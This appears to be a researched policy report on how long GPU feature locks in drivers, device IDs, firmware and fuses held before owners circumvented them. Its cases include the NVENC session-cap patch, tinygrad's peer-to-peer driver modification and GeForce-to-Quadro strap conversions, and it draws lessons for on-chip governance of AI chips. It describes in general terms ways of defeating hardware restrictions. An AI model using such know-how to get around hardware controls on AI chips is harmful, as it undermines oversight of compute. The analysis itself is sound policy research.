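# How long GPU feature locks lasted in drivers, device IDs, firmware and fuses, and what that implies for controls on AI chips

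## What a GPU feature lock is and how to time its failure

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, and companies now also use them to train and run AI models. GPU makers often sell one chip design as several products at different prices, with some functions switched off in the cheaper ones. A feature lock is a limit that the vendor places on a function or speed that the chip could physically deliver. The enforcement layer is where the function is allowed or refused, and it can be the driver, the device ID, the firmware or the fuses. The driver is the vendor's software on the host computer that controls the GPU. The device ID is a number that identifies the card to the computer as a particular product. Firmware is code and settings stored on the card. Fuses are one-time-programmable bits on the chip,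 which the factory sets and nobody can reset.

Owners have tried to remove GPU feature locks for more than twenty years, and their results are now relevant to AI policy. Some proposals call for on-chip governance mechanisms, which are functions in or beside an AI chip that report on its use or restrict it under a rule or licence. The chip's owner would have physical possession of it and might profit from removing the restriction, much like a gamer with a locked graphics card, though the gamer has less money and less at stake.

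### Why vendors disable working circuits

Economists call a deliberately weakened product a damaged good. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) argued that manufacturers may damage part of their output to price discriminate, or charge customers different prices according to what they will pay, and that this can leave everybody better off. A common example is IBM's cheaper laser printer of 1990, which ran at half the speed of the more expensive model. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), *PC Magazine* discovered that the two machines were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down.

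*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee 2007) derives when a seller profits from offering a damaged version alongside the full product. Suppose a customer values the full product at v and the damaged one at λ(v), and either version costs c to make. Selling both is profitable if the ratio (λ(v) − c)/(v − c) falls as v rises, for v near the price a monopolist would charge for the full product alone. The damage must therefore remove a larger share of the product's value for the customers who would pay most than for the rest. Selling the damaged version is never profitable if it is worth the same fraction of the full product to every customer.

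In an invented example, a card costs $100 to make. A gamer values the full card at $500 and a locked version at $480, while an engineering firm values them at $2,000 and $700. If the vendor sells only the full card, its best price is $2,000, at which only the firm buys and the vendor makes a $1,900 profit. If the vendor also sells the locked card at $480, it can charge the firm at most $1,780 for the full card, because at any higher price the firm would prefer the locked one. The two sales bring a profit of $2,060. The vendor and the firm both gain, and the gamer loses nothing. But if the firm learns to unlock the locked card, both customers pay $480 and the vendor's profit drops to $760, so it would do better to sell only the full card.

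The lock in this example has to stop the firm but not every hobbyist, so some commercial locks are flimsy. McAfee's example is a Sharp DVD player that could play European discs. Sharp hid the button for this function under a plastic cover on the remote control, and enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover. McAfee still judged the restriction a likely success, reasonably guessing that the customers who would pay for the function were mostly frequent travellers. This matters for any comparison with AI chips, because a regulator might not accept the amount of circumvention that a vendor can tolerate.

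Graphics cards follow the same pattern. AMD's Radeon HD 6950 and HD 6970 used the same silicon, according to Major_A's *Flash Your HD 6950 to HD 6970 Guide*, a forum copy of an article from the hardware site TechPowerUp. AMD chose each chip's model after making it, and could disable the extra shaders (arithmetic units) through fuses or the card's firmware. The article traces the practice back at least to the Radeon 9500 of 2002.

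A disabled unit counts as a feature lock only if the chip could physically deliver the function. Large chips often leave the factory with faults, and vendors disable the faulty parts and sell the chips. Nvidia planned its GTX 480 with 512 shaders but launched it with 480, which SemiAccurate attributed to binning, the sorting of finished chips by what they can do.

A locked unit and a defective one can look alike from outside. Early in 2025, buyers found GeForce RTX 50 cards with fewer render output units, the circuits that write finished pixels to memory, than Nvidia had specified. Nvidia attributed this to a rare fault in less than 0.5% of three models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia explains the missing ROPs*. TechPowerUp (2025) pointed out that card makers could not set the number of these units in either the silicon or the firmware. heise online's *Nvidia's RTX-5000 partly sold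 with fewer ROPs than specified* added that a firmware update usually cannot revive units that the manufacturer has switched off at chip level. An owner who tries to restore missing units and fails therefore cannot tell whether the lock held or the units were defective. If the restored units run reliably, the owner can conclude that they were not defective.

Whether a product is locked can change during its life. Intel's 486SX processor was a 486DX without its mathematical coprocessor, though in some early versions the coprocessor was present but disabled, according to an entry on "crippleware" hosted by Lysator. Only those early chips were locked, because the later ones lacked the part. A vendor's offer to sell an unlock is the clearest proof that the locked circuits work. When Intel proposed in 2010 to charge $50 for switching on further features of a processor, a commenter on Slashdot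 (2010) pointed out that nobody guarantees an extra core will work once a user unlocks it, whereas Intel guaranteed these features and had turned them off on purpose.

### From power-on to a running program

Whether an owner can reach a restriction depends on when it takes effect between power-on and the first program. The *nVidia GPU introduction* from envytools, a volunteer project that documents Nvidia hardware by reverse engineering, describes a card as carrying the GPU, a separate flash memory chip that holds the video BIOS (the card's start-up code and settings), and a set of small resistors called straps. Anyone with ordinary electronics tools can reach the flash chip and the resistors because they sit on the circuit board, but those tools don't give access to the inside of the GPU.

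The fuses already hold their values when the power comes on, so the owner can change nothing at this step. Software cannot override them later, according to envytools' *PFUSE*, and in the generation that began with Nvidia's G80 chip of 2006 they include masks that disable clusters of compute units and sections of the memory system. The ability to disable individual units arrived with the NV40 of 2004, so the unit counts in envytools' *GPU chips* are maxima, and a given card may have fewer enabled.

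Straps are settings that the chip reads from the pins of its memory bus in the first few clock cycles after a reset. Resistors fitted by the board maker set these values. Straps configure many things that differ between cards with the same GPU, such as the type of memory, and they set some of the last bits of the device ID, up to six depending on the chip. According to envytools' *PSTRAPS*, cards from the NV18 chip of 2002 onwards also load strap settings from flash memory, and since the earlier NV4 the driver has been able to override strap values while the card runs, with immediate effect. The owner of an NV18 or later card can therefore change the same value through the resistors on the board, the settings in flash or a register that the host computer can write to.

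Then firmware runs. The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* describes the flash contents as a series of images that the GPU's boot firmware reads first and the driver reads later. On Nvidia's Ampere generation of 2020, a security program from that flash starts on one of the GPU's small control processors, checks further programs and loads them onto other control processors. One of these programs sets memory timings, power sequencing, clocks and thermal management. Most of the GPU is unusable until this work is complete, and the driver has to wait for a signal before continuing, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)*. The owner can still rewrite the flash chip, but whether the card will run the new contents depends on whether anything checks them.

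The driver comes last and runs on the owner's computer. It reads the card's identity from a control unit that also holds the on and off bits for the GPU's other engines (envytools' *PMC* gives the layout), and decides which functions to offer. NVIDIA's notes to its open-source Linux driver list supported products by device ID and, where that is not enough, by two more numbers that identify the card's maker and model. One release of this driver treated consumer and workstation cards as unsupported unless the owner changed one setting. A driver can also apply restrictions even as a program launches. *Setting the number of compute units* (Debian ROCm Team, 2026) explains that AMD's driver lets a user limit how many compute units a program may occupy. This has a similar effect to a fuse that disables compute units, but the user can lift the limit at any time.

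### What the word "layer" hides

Calling something a "firmware lock" or a "fuse lock" conflates three questions: where the restriction is recorded, which component reads that record and acts on it, and what keeps the owner from altering that component.

| Layer | Record of the restriction | Component that acts on it | What protects that component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Code or settings on the host computer | The driver | Little, since the owner runs the computer |
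| Device ID | Strap resistors, or strap settings in flash | Usually the driver, which looks up the ID | Little, as above |
| Unsigned firmware | The card's flash memory | Control processors on the GPU | Only the difficulty of writing to the flash |
| Signed firmware | The card's flash memory | Control processors on the GPU | A signature check that starts from memory nobody can rewrite |
| Fuses | One-time bits on the chip | Circuits on the chip, or firmware that reads the bits | The silicon itself, or whatever protects that firmware |

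A lock is only as strong as the weakest entry in its row. Device IDs are the clearest example. An owner can change the ID so that an unmodified driver identifies the card as a more expensive product, or leave the ID alone and modify the driver. Making the ID permanent would block only the first method.

The last row needs the same care because, although a fuse is permanent, software on some chips reads a copy of its value. Nvidia's Tegra processors, for example, keep the values of certain fuses in a set of registers, according to *Fuses*, a page on SwitchBrew, a wiki by people who study the Nintendo Switch console. If firmware interprets the bit, the limit may fail even though the bit is permanent.

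A fuse can also make a chip require authentication, without recording a limit. AMD's *Disabling Control Registers Setup* lists such a fuse for chips whose circuits the customer configures by loading a file. Once set, the fuse forces the chip to authenticate every such file, so it addresses only the third question. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs use a different arrangement. They keep settings such as error correction and confidential computing, which shields data from the machine's operator, in memory on the card that is designed to be easy to rewrite. A dedicated security processor controls requests to read or change those settings.

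### Signatures, secure boot and rollback protection

A digital signature lets a chip check who produced a piece of code. The vendor computes a hash, a short number that changes if any bit of the code changes, and transforms it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature fits the code, but cannot make a new one. The start-up security program on Ampere cards carries signatures of this type, made with 3,072-bit RSA keys, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. An owner can copy and read such firmware, but changing a single instruction makes the signature invalid. The vendor has to keep the private key secret, and the chip needs its own way of recognising the right public key, since an attacker could otherwise supply a forged program together with a forged key. Some older designs worked differently. The security processor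 in the Switch had hardware for only one cipher, AES, according to *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (hexkyz and SciresM, 2021). In such a cipher, the same secret key both makes and checks an authentication code, so the chip has to hide a key that the owner could use to authenticate modified code.

Secure boot applies a signature check to each stage of start-up. The first stage, which nothing checks, is a boot program in read-only memory that neither the owner nor the vendor can alter once the chip is made. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes three levels of privilege on Nvidia's control processors. The boot ROM verifies "heavy secure" code, which can reach nearly everything on the chip; this code then verifies and starts "light secure" code, which has fewer rights. Unsigned code can also run, but without privileges, according to comments in the Linux kernel's *falcon.rs*.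 Nvidia shortened the chain with the Hopper and Blackwell generations. A separate security processor starts from its own ROM as soon as power arrives, before the host's driver has loaded, and authenticates the next program, which then authenticates the main control firmware (Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*). The driver still delivers the code, but an altered version will not start. Secure boot does not detect bugs in signed programs, and an owner who finds one may be able to use that program's privileges.

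Rollback protection is meant to stop an owner from reinstalling the old program, which is still correctly signed, after the vendor fixes such a bug. The chip keeps a minimum version number in fuses and refuses anything older. Fuses change in one direction only, so the number can only rise. The Switch's processor has two groups of fuses for "anti-downgrade control", according to SwitchBrew. On the GPU side, the Linux driver looks up a "fused version" before it chooses which signature to present with heavy secure firmware (the function is in the Linux kernel's *hal.rs*). On Ampere chips, it reads these version numbers from fuse registers, with separate entries for different processors and programs, as Debian's *ga102.rs* shows. This scheme has a gap if the new firmware is what raises the number, because an owner who never installs it keeps a chip that accepts the old firmware.

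### Measuring time to circumvention

Time to circumvention runs from the first sale of the locked product to the first public method that restores the function. Each part of this definition is a choice that affects the resulting numbers.

A lock's lifetime is better counted from the product's first sale than from its announcement, because hardly anyone outside the company has a card to test in the weeks or months between. Vendors sometimes strengthen a lock in later batches of the same product. The strengthened lock is best treated as a new case with its own start date, because otherwise the early break of the weaker version hides how long the stronger one lasted.

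The end point is harder to define. A partial break restores some of the lost speed, or restores it only in certain programs, while a full break makes the cheap card perform like the expensive one. Even a full break may be hard to repeat if it needs rare equipment or works on only one card in ten. A vendor is hurt once ordinary customers can repeat the break, but a regulator worried about a few well-funded buyers may find even one laboratory's success too many. Under the definition used here, a lock ends when a public method restores the function. A partial break therefore does not count as the end, though its date should be recorded separately. Private breaks do not count either, so the published times are too long wherever a private break came first.

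Calendar time is also a poor measure of how hard people tried to break a lock. Hexkyz and SciresM wrote in November 2021 that they and their colleagues had a copy of the security processor's firmware early in the Switch's life and could study it at length. They couldn't experiment on the processor until 2018, when a separate flaw in the console gave them access to it. Measuring from the console's sale would count those months of waiting as time the lock withstood attack. Effort would be a better measure, but almost nobody records it, so calendar time has to substitute for it. A long time suggests a strong lock only where many people wanted the function and had the means to try to unlock it.

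### Locks with no known break

Some locks have no known break. If such a lock has stood for three years, its time to circumvention is more than three years, which statisticians call a censored observation. Leaving these locks out because they have no end date badly biases the result.

Leaving out locks that are still unbroken makes locks seem to fail sooner than they do. In an invented example, owners broke three of five locks after 2, 6 and 20 months, and the other two are still intact at 36 and 60 months. The median lifetime of the five is 20 months, however long the last two survive. Without the two unbroken locks, the median drops to 6 months, and the locks seem to fail more than three times as fast.

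The median is this easy to read only when the unbroken locks are also the oldest. Suppose one of the two had been on sale for just 4 months. It was still unbroken at 2 months, when the first lock broke, but nobody can know whether it would have lasted past 6 months, when the second did. The usual method for such cases, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts only the locks still under observation at each break. Four of five survive the break at 2 months. At 6 months, two of the three still under observation survive, so the estimated share still unbroken is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. At 20 months, one of two survives and the share falls to 27%. This is the first time it drops below one half, so the median is again 20 months. If owners had broken only two of the five original locks, the share would never have dropped below 60%, and the data would give only a lower bound for the median.

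The estimator assumes that observation of a lock ends for reasons unrelated to how close the lock was to failing. This assumption is doubtful for graphics cards. A vendor may withdraw a limit because attackers are getting closer to breaking it, and attackers lose interest in a card once its successor is cheaper and faster. Loss of interest is probably more common, and it makes old unbroken locks look stronger than they are, because the months after attackers stop trying still count as survival time.

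## Limits enforced in the driver

In the simplest feature lock, the chip can do the work and only the driver blocks the request. The owner can always remove the block, because it is a few instructions in a file on the owner's disk. The driver compares a number with a limit to decide whether to allow the request, and anyone who finds that comparison can change it. Operating systems can check a driver's signature before loading it, but the owner administers the operating system and can set it to accept a different driver. The vendor can make the comparison hard to find in the code, which delays an attacker but doesn't prevent them from editing the file.

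Once someone has published a way to alter the driver, the vendor's remedy is to release a new version. Owners don't have to install it, though refusing becomes harder over time, because an old driver doesn't support new cards and eventually stops working with new operating systems. But owners can alter the new version too, since it also runs on their computers. A vendor can also lift a lock by mistake, as Nvidia did in 2021 when it released a driver that removed its limit on cryptocurrency mining.

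Two Nvidia restrictions come close to being enforced only in the driver. Virtual GPU unlocking, which lets several virtual machines share a consumer card, also involves altered driver software, but whether sharing is allowed depends on the card's device ID.

### Nvidia's cap on video encoding

Most of Nvidia's recent GPUs contain NVENC, a dedicated video-compression circuit separate from the units that draw images. Nvidia caps how many videos its consumer GeForce cards can encode at once. Its more expensive Quadro workstation cards have no fixed cap.

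The cap replaced a stricter lock that required a licence key to use the encoder. In *NVENC Feature not available for current license key type*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, owners of GeForce GTX 660 and 780 cards reported that Nvidia's sample program detected the encoder but stopped because they lacked the right key. On 14 February 2014, hdgaming360 (2014) reported an encoder error on the forum of the streaming program OBS. An OBS developer replied that the user needed either a key or a newer driver that did not require one.

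The newer drivers introduced the cap. In another thread on Nvidia's forum, *Session count limitation for NVENC*, a user reported having run more than two encoding sessions at once on a GTX 750 Ti with an older driver and a special key. Later drivers, the user wrote, needed no key but limited the number of sessions. Developers of the remote-desktop program Xpra encountered the two-session limit in version 4 of Nvidia's encoder development kit, dated July 2014 in the revision table of NVIDIA (2015). The cap therefore began between February and about July 2014. The Xpra developers considered staying on older drivers and an older Linux kernel so that their keys would still work, but they would have lost some of the new kit's improvements.

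Nvidia's drivers almost certainly counted encoding sessions on the host, because the limit applied across cards and an encoder on one card has no obvious way to detect what another card is doing. In *Session count limitation for NVENC*, the owner of two GTX 690 cards, with four GPUs between them, could still open only two sessions. *Quadro vs GeForce for Parallel Encoding* quotes Nvidia's notes for version 5 of the kit, under which a single low-end card limited the whole computer to two sessions, even if the computer also contained high-end cards. Nvidia later changed this rule to count only the sessions on cards it classed as "non-qualified".

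The hardware's own limits are on speed and memory. The engineer who started the session-count thread ran up to 25 sessions on a Quadro K4200, which together produced about 240 full-HD frames per second, or fewer than 10 per session. The GTX 750 Ti user saw no gain in total speed beyond two sessions. Lifting the cap lets an owner run more streams at once, which is useful for slow or small ones, but it doesn't make the encoder faster.

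### A patch for every driver release

The best-known patch for the cap is *nvidia-patch*, by a developer who uses the name keylase. Its earliest trace is Snawoot's *nvidia-patch* (2016), a copy of the project with a GitHub creation date of 23 July 2016, though that date does not prove that the patch worked then. The first dated recommendation is from 18 July 2018, when Dennis Mungai linked to the patch in *Failed creating CUDA context for NVENC* (Veeramachaneni, 2018), a mailing-list thread about a Quadro card that failed at around 30 streams. The time to circumvention is therefore between two and four and a half years, unless an earlier patch left no trace.

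The limit was enforced in the driver, not in firmware as Mungai described. According to keylase's early description in *nvidia-patch*, the patch that removes the limit alters one library file in the driver and can restore the original from a copy. It changes nothing on the card, so it would not have removed a limit set in firmware.

That early version supported eleven Linux drivers, from 375.39 to 410.79. The list had to keep growing because the patch looked for particular bytes, which any release can move. This can happen even if Nvidia isn't trying to block the patch, because recompiling a program rearranges its code. illnyang wrote *nvlax* to avoid these repeated updates by analysing the instructions around the check instead of matching a fixed pattern. illnyang tested it on three Linux drivers, from 470.74 to 495.44.

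Volunteers updated the original patch for years. Ecosyste.ms' *keylase/nvidia-patch issues and pull requests*, a listing from about early 2025, shows users asking for support for each new driver and contributors adding it, in two cases about a week later. By then the project had nearly 900 numbered requests and fixes. The contributor behind most of the recent Linux fixes had just opened a request titled "New maintainer needed", and a request for the latest driver had been open for ten days. New driver releases restored the cap only briefly, but they made the patch depend on a few people's spare time.

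Nvidia meanwhile raised the cap itself. The first increase, from two sessions to three, came in 2020. A user reported it in *New Nvidia driver allows 3 Nvenc instances* (2020), and NVIDIA's *NVENC Application Note* for version 10 of the kit confirms it. The cap rose to five in March 2023, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Enables More Encoding Streams on GeForce Consumer GPUs* (2023), and to eight in January 2024, according to a user in *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 8 concurrent encoding sessions* (2024). A December 2025 driver raised it to twelve. vMix's *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 12 NVENC hardware encodes* (2025) describes a successful test on an RTX 5070, although Nvidia's release notes did not seem to mention the change.

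These increases are further evidence that the limit was in software. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce users can now encode more simultaneous streams* reported that the 2023 change applied to cards as old as the GTX 750 Ti, so a card about nine years old went from its original two sessions to five without any change to its hardware.

It is unclear why Nvidia raised the cap. Techgage could not explain the first increase, but noted that hacked drivers had already shown that the limit was in software. A user in the 2024 thread credited the patches, while a commenter on Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs* pointed to Intel's cheaper cards, which had no artificial cap. Both explanations are guesses, but competition seems at least as likely as the patches, because Nvidia left the cap at two for almost two years after people were openly recommending the patch.

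Nvidia also has a legal barrier. Its *nvenc 12.2.72 License Info* forbids developers from bypassing any technical limitation in the encoder development kit, but the patch alters a library that comes with the driver.

### Direct memory access between GeForce cards

When several GPUs run one AI model, they constantly exchange intermediate results. Peer-to-peer access lets one GPU read and write another's memory directly, without sending the data through the computer's main memory. In *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, a reply that appears to come from Nvidia staff says that GeForce RTX 50 cards do not support peer-to-peer access and refers the user to Nvidia's workstation and data-centre cards.

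The lack of peer-to-peer access on the RTX 4090, which went on sale in October 2022, is harder to interpret than the encoder cap because it first looked like a fault. Owners in *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box* reported that with early drivers, programs running on two cards hung or produced wrong results. Driver 525.105.17 fixed these problems for some owners but did not give them working peer-to-peer access. One owner found that three cards performed barely better than two. Later drivers reported peer-to-peer access as disabled.

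In April 2024, about 18 months after the RTX 4090 first went on sale, the developers of tinygrad, an open-source machine-learning framework, published a modified Nvidia driver that restored direct access between GPUs. Older cards exposed only a small part of their memory to other devices, so Nvidia gave them a separate mechanism for copying between GPUs. This mechanism was reportedly absent or disabled on the RTX 4090, but the card could expose all of its memory through a window in the computer's address space, known as BAR1, and the modified driver sent the data that way. The RTX 5090 also has a BAR1 window, which diagnostic output in *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs* lists as 32,768 MiB, the size of the card's entire memory.

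This was a feature lock if the feature is direct access between cards, because the chip could always provide that and only the driver blocked it. If the feature is the old copying mechanism, the chip may have lacked it, and the driver may have been correctly reporting that it was unavailable. The first reading fits the definition used here, which concerns functions and speeds rather than particular circuits. The case also shows that removing hardware enforces a limit only if no other part of the chip can do the same job.

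The same thing happened with the RTX 5090. In the spring 2025 thread about that card, one commenter pointed to the modified driver but said it did not yet cover the 50 series. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* describes a user who had it working on two RTX 5090s by 2026. The date of the first success is unknown, so the lock on this card could have lasted anywhere from a few months to somewhat more than a year.

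### What open kernel modules changed

A kernel module is the part of a driver that runs inside the operating system, with full access to the hardware. Nvidia began publishing source code for its Linux kernel modules in May 2022, and its installation notes explain how advanced users can build them, provided the version matches the rest of the driver. Tinygrad's developers could therefore read and edit the source, whereas anyone altering the encoder cap has to find the check in compiled code.

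The driver's source code was public before the RTX 4090 went on sale, but another 18 months passed before the lock was broken. Finding the second route took someone who understood the hardware and cared enough about linking several consumer cards to look for it.

Its clearer effect was to make patches easier to maintain. Developers can read a change to source code and carry it over to the next release, often with most of it intact. *Enabling NCCL P2P Communication for NVIDIA RTX 4090 Workstations* (2025) used a tinygrad version for driver 565.57.01, and the RTX 5090 tests of 2026 used a related modification for driver 610.43.03. The encoder patch benefited much less because the library it alters is still available only in compiled form.

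Nvidia cannot easily reverse this, because on Linux it supports only the open modules for the Blackwell generation, which includes the RTX 50 cards. It could still move a lock's decision out of those modules and into signed firmware on the card, which would make it a firmware lock.

### What direct access was worth

The benefit of breaking a lock matters when judging how long it lasted, since few people will work hard for a small gain. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* reports the most careful of the available measurements. It compares a 27-billion-parameter language model running on two RTX 5090s with direct access on and off, and all other settings unchanged. Logs confirmed that the data took different routes. The tests covered three prompt lengths, each with one, four or eight simultaneous users.

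Direct access raised throughput by 2.7% on average. Eight of the nine results were gains, and the range was from a loss of 1.9% to a gain of 4.7%. Each combination had only one timed run, so differences this small could be noise. An earlier test on the same machine found direct access 5–7% slower, using a different configuration and repeated runs of a long coding task.

Copies between the cards ran at about 14.1 GB per second, compared with roughly 1.9 GB per second through the processor in earlier measurements on that machine. Copying became about seven times as fast, but output rose by less than 3%, which suggests that these two cards spent little of their time waiting for large transfers.

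A pair of RTX 3090s showed larger gains of 10–30%, but *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* points out that this test combined the driver patch with other changes. The test also used a different type of model, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each piece of text, and the owner had tuned the software for it, so the patch's share of the gain is unknown. Both tests used only two cards and measured a finished model producing text. Training on more cards involves heavier traffic between them, which is what owners of several RTX 4090s complained about most.

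## Limits tied to a card's device ID

A driver that restricts GeForce cards but not workstation cards must first identify which kind is installed, usually by reading the device ID. Guru3D, the website that distributed the tuning program RivaTuner, described how Nvidia's drivers did this in the early 2000s. The driver calculated an internal capability code from the ID. The driver's component for OpenGL, a programming interface common in professional 3D software, then used the code to choose its optimisations and to disable some functions, such as drawing smooth-edged lines in hardware, on cards that were not Quadros.

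A card reports its device ID without any proof that the ID is true. Nvidia publishes the IDs of the cards its drivers support, so an owner can easily look up the ID of a more expensive product. Proposals for licensing AI chips would instead require each chip to have a unique identity that is hard to alter.

To get around these limits, owners have changed the strap resistors on the board, overridden the straps in software, or altered the device ID inside the driver without modifying the card. Only the first method requires soldering.

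### GeForce cards as Quadros

The first conversions turned GeForce 256 cards into Quadros. Hobbyists' benchmarks of the converted cards date from July 2000, about nine months after the GeForce 256 went on sale in October 1999. Resistors on the surface of the board set the device ID, and moving one or two of them was enough to change it.

Converting a Quadro into a GeForce also changed how the driver ran the card. Reputator, a hardware collector on the retro-computing forum VOGONS, wanted a GeForce 256 for benchmarking and had a Quadro with the same chip. After Reputator moved two resistors, the driver treated the card as a GeForce, and Quake III ran at 31.1 frames per second instead of 27 at the same core clock. A Quadro2 Pro converted into a GeForce2 Ultra rose from 71.6 to 81.6 frames per second in Quake III but gained nothing in Doom 3. The chips had not changed, so the gains of about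 15% almost certainly came from different driver settings.

Alexey Nikolaychuk, the developer of RivaTuner, then wrote SoftQuadro, a patch that altered Nvidia's driver to enable the Quadro functions on a GeForce. Soldering had been the only way to do this before, according to the technology news site Warp2Search, so the patch opened the functions to people who would not solder an expensive card. It probably dates from around 2001, because Guru3D's description lists only Quadro models older than the Quadro DCC, which Nvidia announced in May of that year, while Warp2Search also mentions the DCC. That would put the patch one and a half to two years after the GeForce 256 went on sale, but the lock on that card had already failed in 2000.

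RivaTuner later included NVStrap, a small program that loaded before the rest of Windows and overrode the device ID. Neither Windows nor Nvidia's driver could then detect the real ID, according to Neowin's *RivaTuner 2.0 Release Candidate 11*. Changing the ID was no longer enough on Nvidia's newest chips at the time, the NV17 and NV25 of 2002, because they had what the release notes called "hardwired protection". Reputator, who had also tried changing the ID in software, concluded that the driver reads a register on the card that software cannot alter. But the check was still in the driver, and a further patch disabled it. Another VOGONS user wrote that drivers before version 27 did not need this patch.

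The softmods then had to be kept up to date, as the encoder patch later did. *Installing SoftQuadro4*, a hobbyist's guide, reports success with driver 41.09 and failure with 53.04 and 56.72. One RivaTuner release in October 2004 updated its patches for seven Nvidia drivers, according to TechPowerUp (2004). Techgage noted that a version from about 2005 unlocked only some of the newer protected cards. A user on Guru3D's forum later wrote that NVStrap supported no chips newer than the G80 series, which dates from 2006.

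### Straps in flash memory and on the board

RivaTuner's method stopped working there, but users could still change the card's own strap settings. *GTX480 to C2050 hack or unlocking TCC-mode on GeForce* (ijsfz, 2011) described making a GeForce GTX 480 identify itself as a Tesla C2050, a computing card with the same chip. It appeared in March 2011, about eleven months after the GTX 480 went on sale in April 2010. Only a checksum protected the strap settings in the card's flash memory. A checksum detects accidental errors, but anyone who changes the data can recalculate it.

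ijsfz wanted TCC, a driver mode that avoids the Windows graphics system, because slow copying between the computer and the card was holding up a physics simulation. Nvidia reserved this mode for Tesla cards. With the new ID, its ordinary driver offered the mode, and copies from the computer's ordinary memory to the card rose from about 3.4 to 5.1 GB per second. Another user pointed out that GeForce owners on Linux could have this speed without changing anything, since the bottleneck was in Windows.

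Two years later, *Hacking NVidia Cards into their Professional Counterparts* (gnif, 2013), a post on the EEVblog electronics forum, described using the same resistors to convert a GTX 690 into a Quadro. gnif had bought the card partly to drive several screens, but Nvidia's Linux driver allowed that only on Quadros. The Quadro K5000, which had the same GPU, cost over $1,000 more. gnif posted the conversion on 15 March 2013, about ten months after the GTX 690 went on sale in May 2012, and Hackaday (2013) reported it three days later. According to gnif, Nvidia had deleted an earlier post from its own forum.

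On this generation, the chip measured each strap as one of several levels, not just on or off, so a single resistor could set a whole hexadecimal digit of the ID. This made the scheme less obvious, but gnif still recognised likely straps without a circuit diagram, because the board had empty alternative positions for them. The first conversion covered only one of the card's two GPUs.

gnif believed that Nvidia had already closed the flash-memory route by making its drivers read only the resistors. gordan and mrkrad (2013) discussed the question in a later part of the same thread, where gordan wrote that every generation from the GeForce 8 to the 500 series still accepted a full change through stored straps. This is more convincing, because gordan had converted several of these cards, and a GTX 580 owner in the Nvidia forum thread later succeeded in the same way. According to gordan, Nvidia's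 actual change came with the 600 series, when it left the upper part of the ID to the resistors alone. Software could still turn a GTX 680 into a Tesla K10, whose ID is close to the original, but turning it into a Quadro K5000 required solder. Firmware signing later closed some of the remaining strap changes.

One owner changed both the resistors and the stored settings on a GTX 670. Linux then listed the card as a Quadro K5000, while Nvidia's driver identified it as a Quadro K3000M.

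### Functions that stayed locked

A changed ID often restored only part of what the more expensive card offered. In a forum post about its Tesla 20 series, NVIDIA listed three technical advantages over the GTX 470 and 480: faster double-precision arithmetic (calculations with about 16 significant digits, which many scientific programs need), error-correcting memory, and a second copy engine, which lets the card send and receive data at the same time. ijsfz's tests covered all three:

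| Function | GTX 480 as sold | Same model reporting as Tesla C2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision, billion operations per second | 168.2 | 168.1 |
| Error-correcting memory | Off | Off |
| Copy engines reported | 1 | 2 |

Giving the driver the Tesla's ID restored only the copy engine. The double-precision units could probably have run much faster, as Myers (2010), in *IMPORTANT! Nvidia's 400 series crippled by Nvidia*, put their unrestricted speed at about 673 billion operations per second, four times the actual speed. Since the new ID did not change that speed, the limit was probably somewhere on the card and not in the driver's response to the ID.

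Results also varied between cards. A GTX 580 that reported as a Tesla M2090 gained no second copy engine, according to a contributor to the thread *GTX480 to C2050 hack or unlocking TCC-mode on GeForce*. Around 2015, another owner in that thread converted two GTX 480s and got the second copy engine but could not switch on TCC, even with a driver from 2011. The same owner was able to switch on TCC on a converted GTX 580. Nvidia later allowed TCC on the GeForce Titan X without modification.

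The shortfall was clearest on the GTS 450. gordan found that one reporting as a Quadro 2000 scored about 40% higher in tests based on Maya, a 3D animation program, but remained far behind a real Quadro 2000. gordan suspected that Nvidia physically cut the missing functions out of the chip before packaging it. The scores fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a driver that checked something besides the device ID could also cause the shortfall. Another contributor to the thread, working with an older Quadro, was sure the driver checked something else.

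gordan also copied the complete firmware of a Quadro K5000 onto a GTX 680 with the same amount of memory. The card worked, but a brief look at a professional graphics benchmark showed no obvious gain. A setting for error-correcting memory appeared in the Windows driver and stayed on after a restart. Yet the card's usable memory did not shrink, as it should when some of it stores the correction data. On mrkrad's converted workstation card, it fell from 6 GB to 5.3 GB. Nvidia's Linux tool also reported error correction as unavailable on gordan's card, so the Windows driver was probably offering a function that the card could not perform.

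### GeForce cards in virtual machines

By September 2013, gordan considered passthrough the main reason to change a card's ID. Passthrough gives a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, direct control of a graphics card. Nvidia's driver refused to run GeForce cards this way and reported error 43, but some Quadros were exempt, according to a user in *No more code error 43?*. In 2014, a contributor to *Hacking NVidia Cards into their Professional Counterparts* reported that a GTX 660 worked in passthrough once it identified itself as a Quadro K4000.

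Later, owners could bypass the limit more easily by configuring the virtual machine so that the driver could not detect it. Like changing the ID, this worked because the driver based its decision on information that the owner controlled.

Nvidia withdrew the restriction in driver 465.89, released on 30 March 2021. Its announcement, quoted in GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA releases the 465.19.01 beta driver for Linux* (2021), covered desktop cards from the Kepler generation of 2012 onwards and suggested uses such as playing Windows games on a Linux computer. A day later, in the mailing-list post *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine*, Kővágó (2021) removed the settings that hid a virtual machine and found that a GTX 980 still worked. Kozicki (2021) said on the same list that users gained a commitment from Nvidia and no longer needed the workaround.

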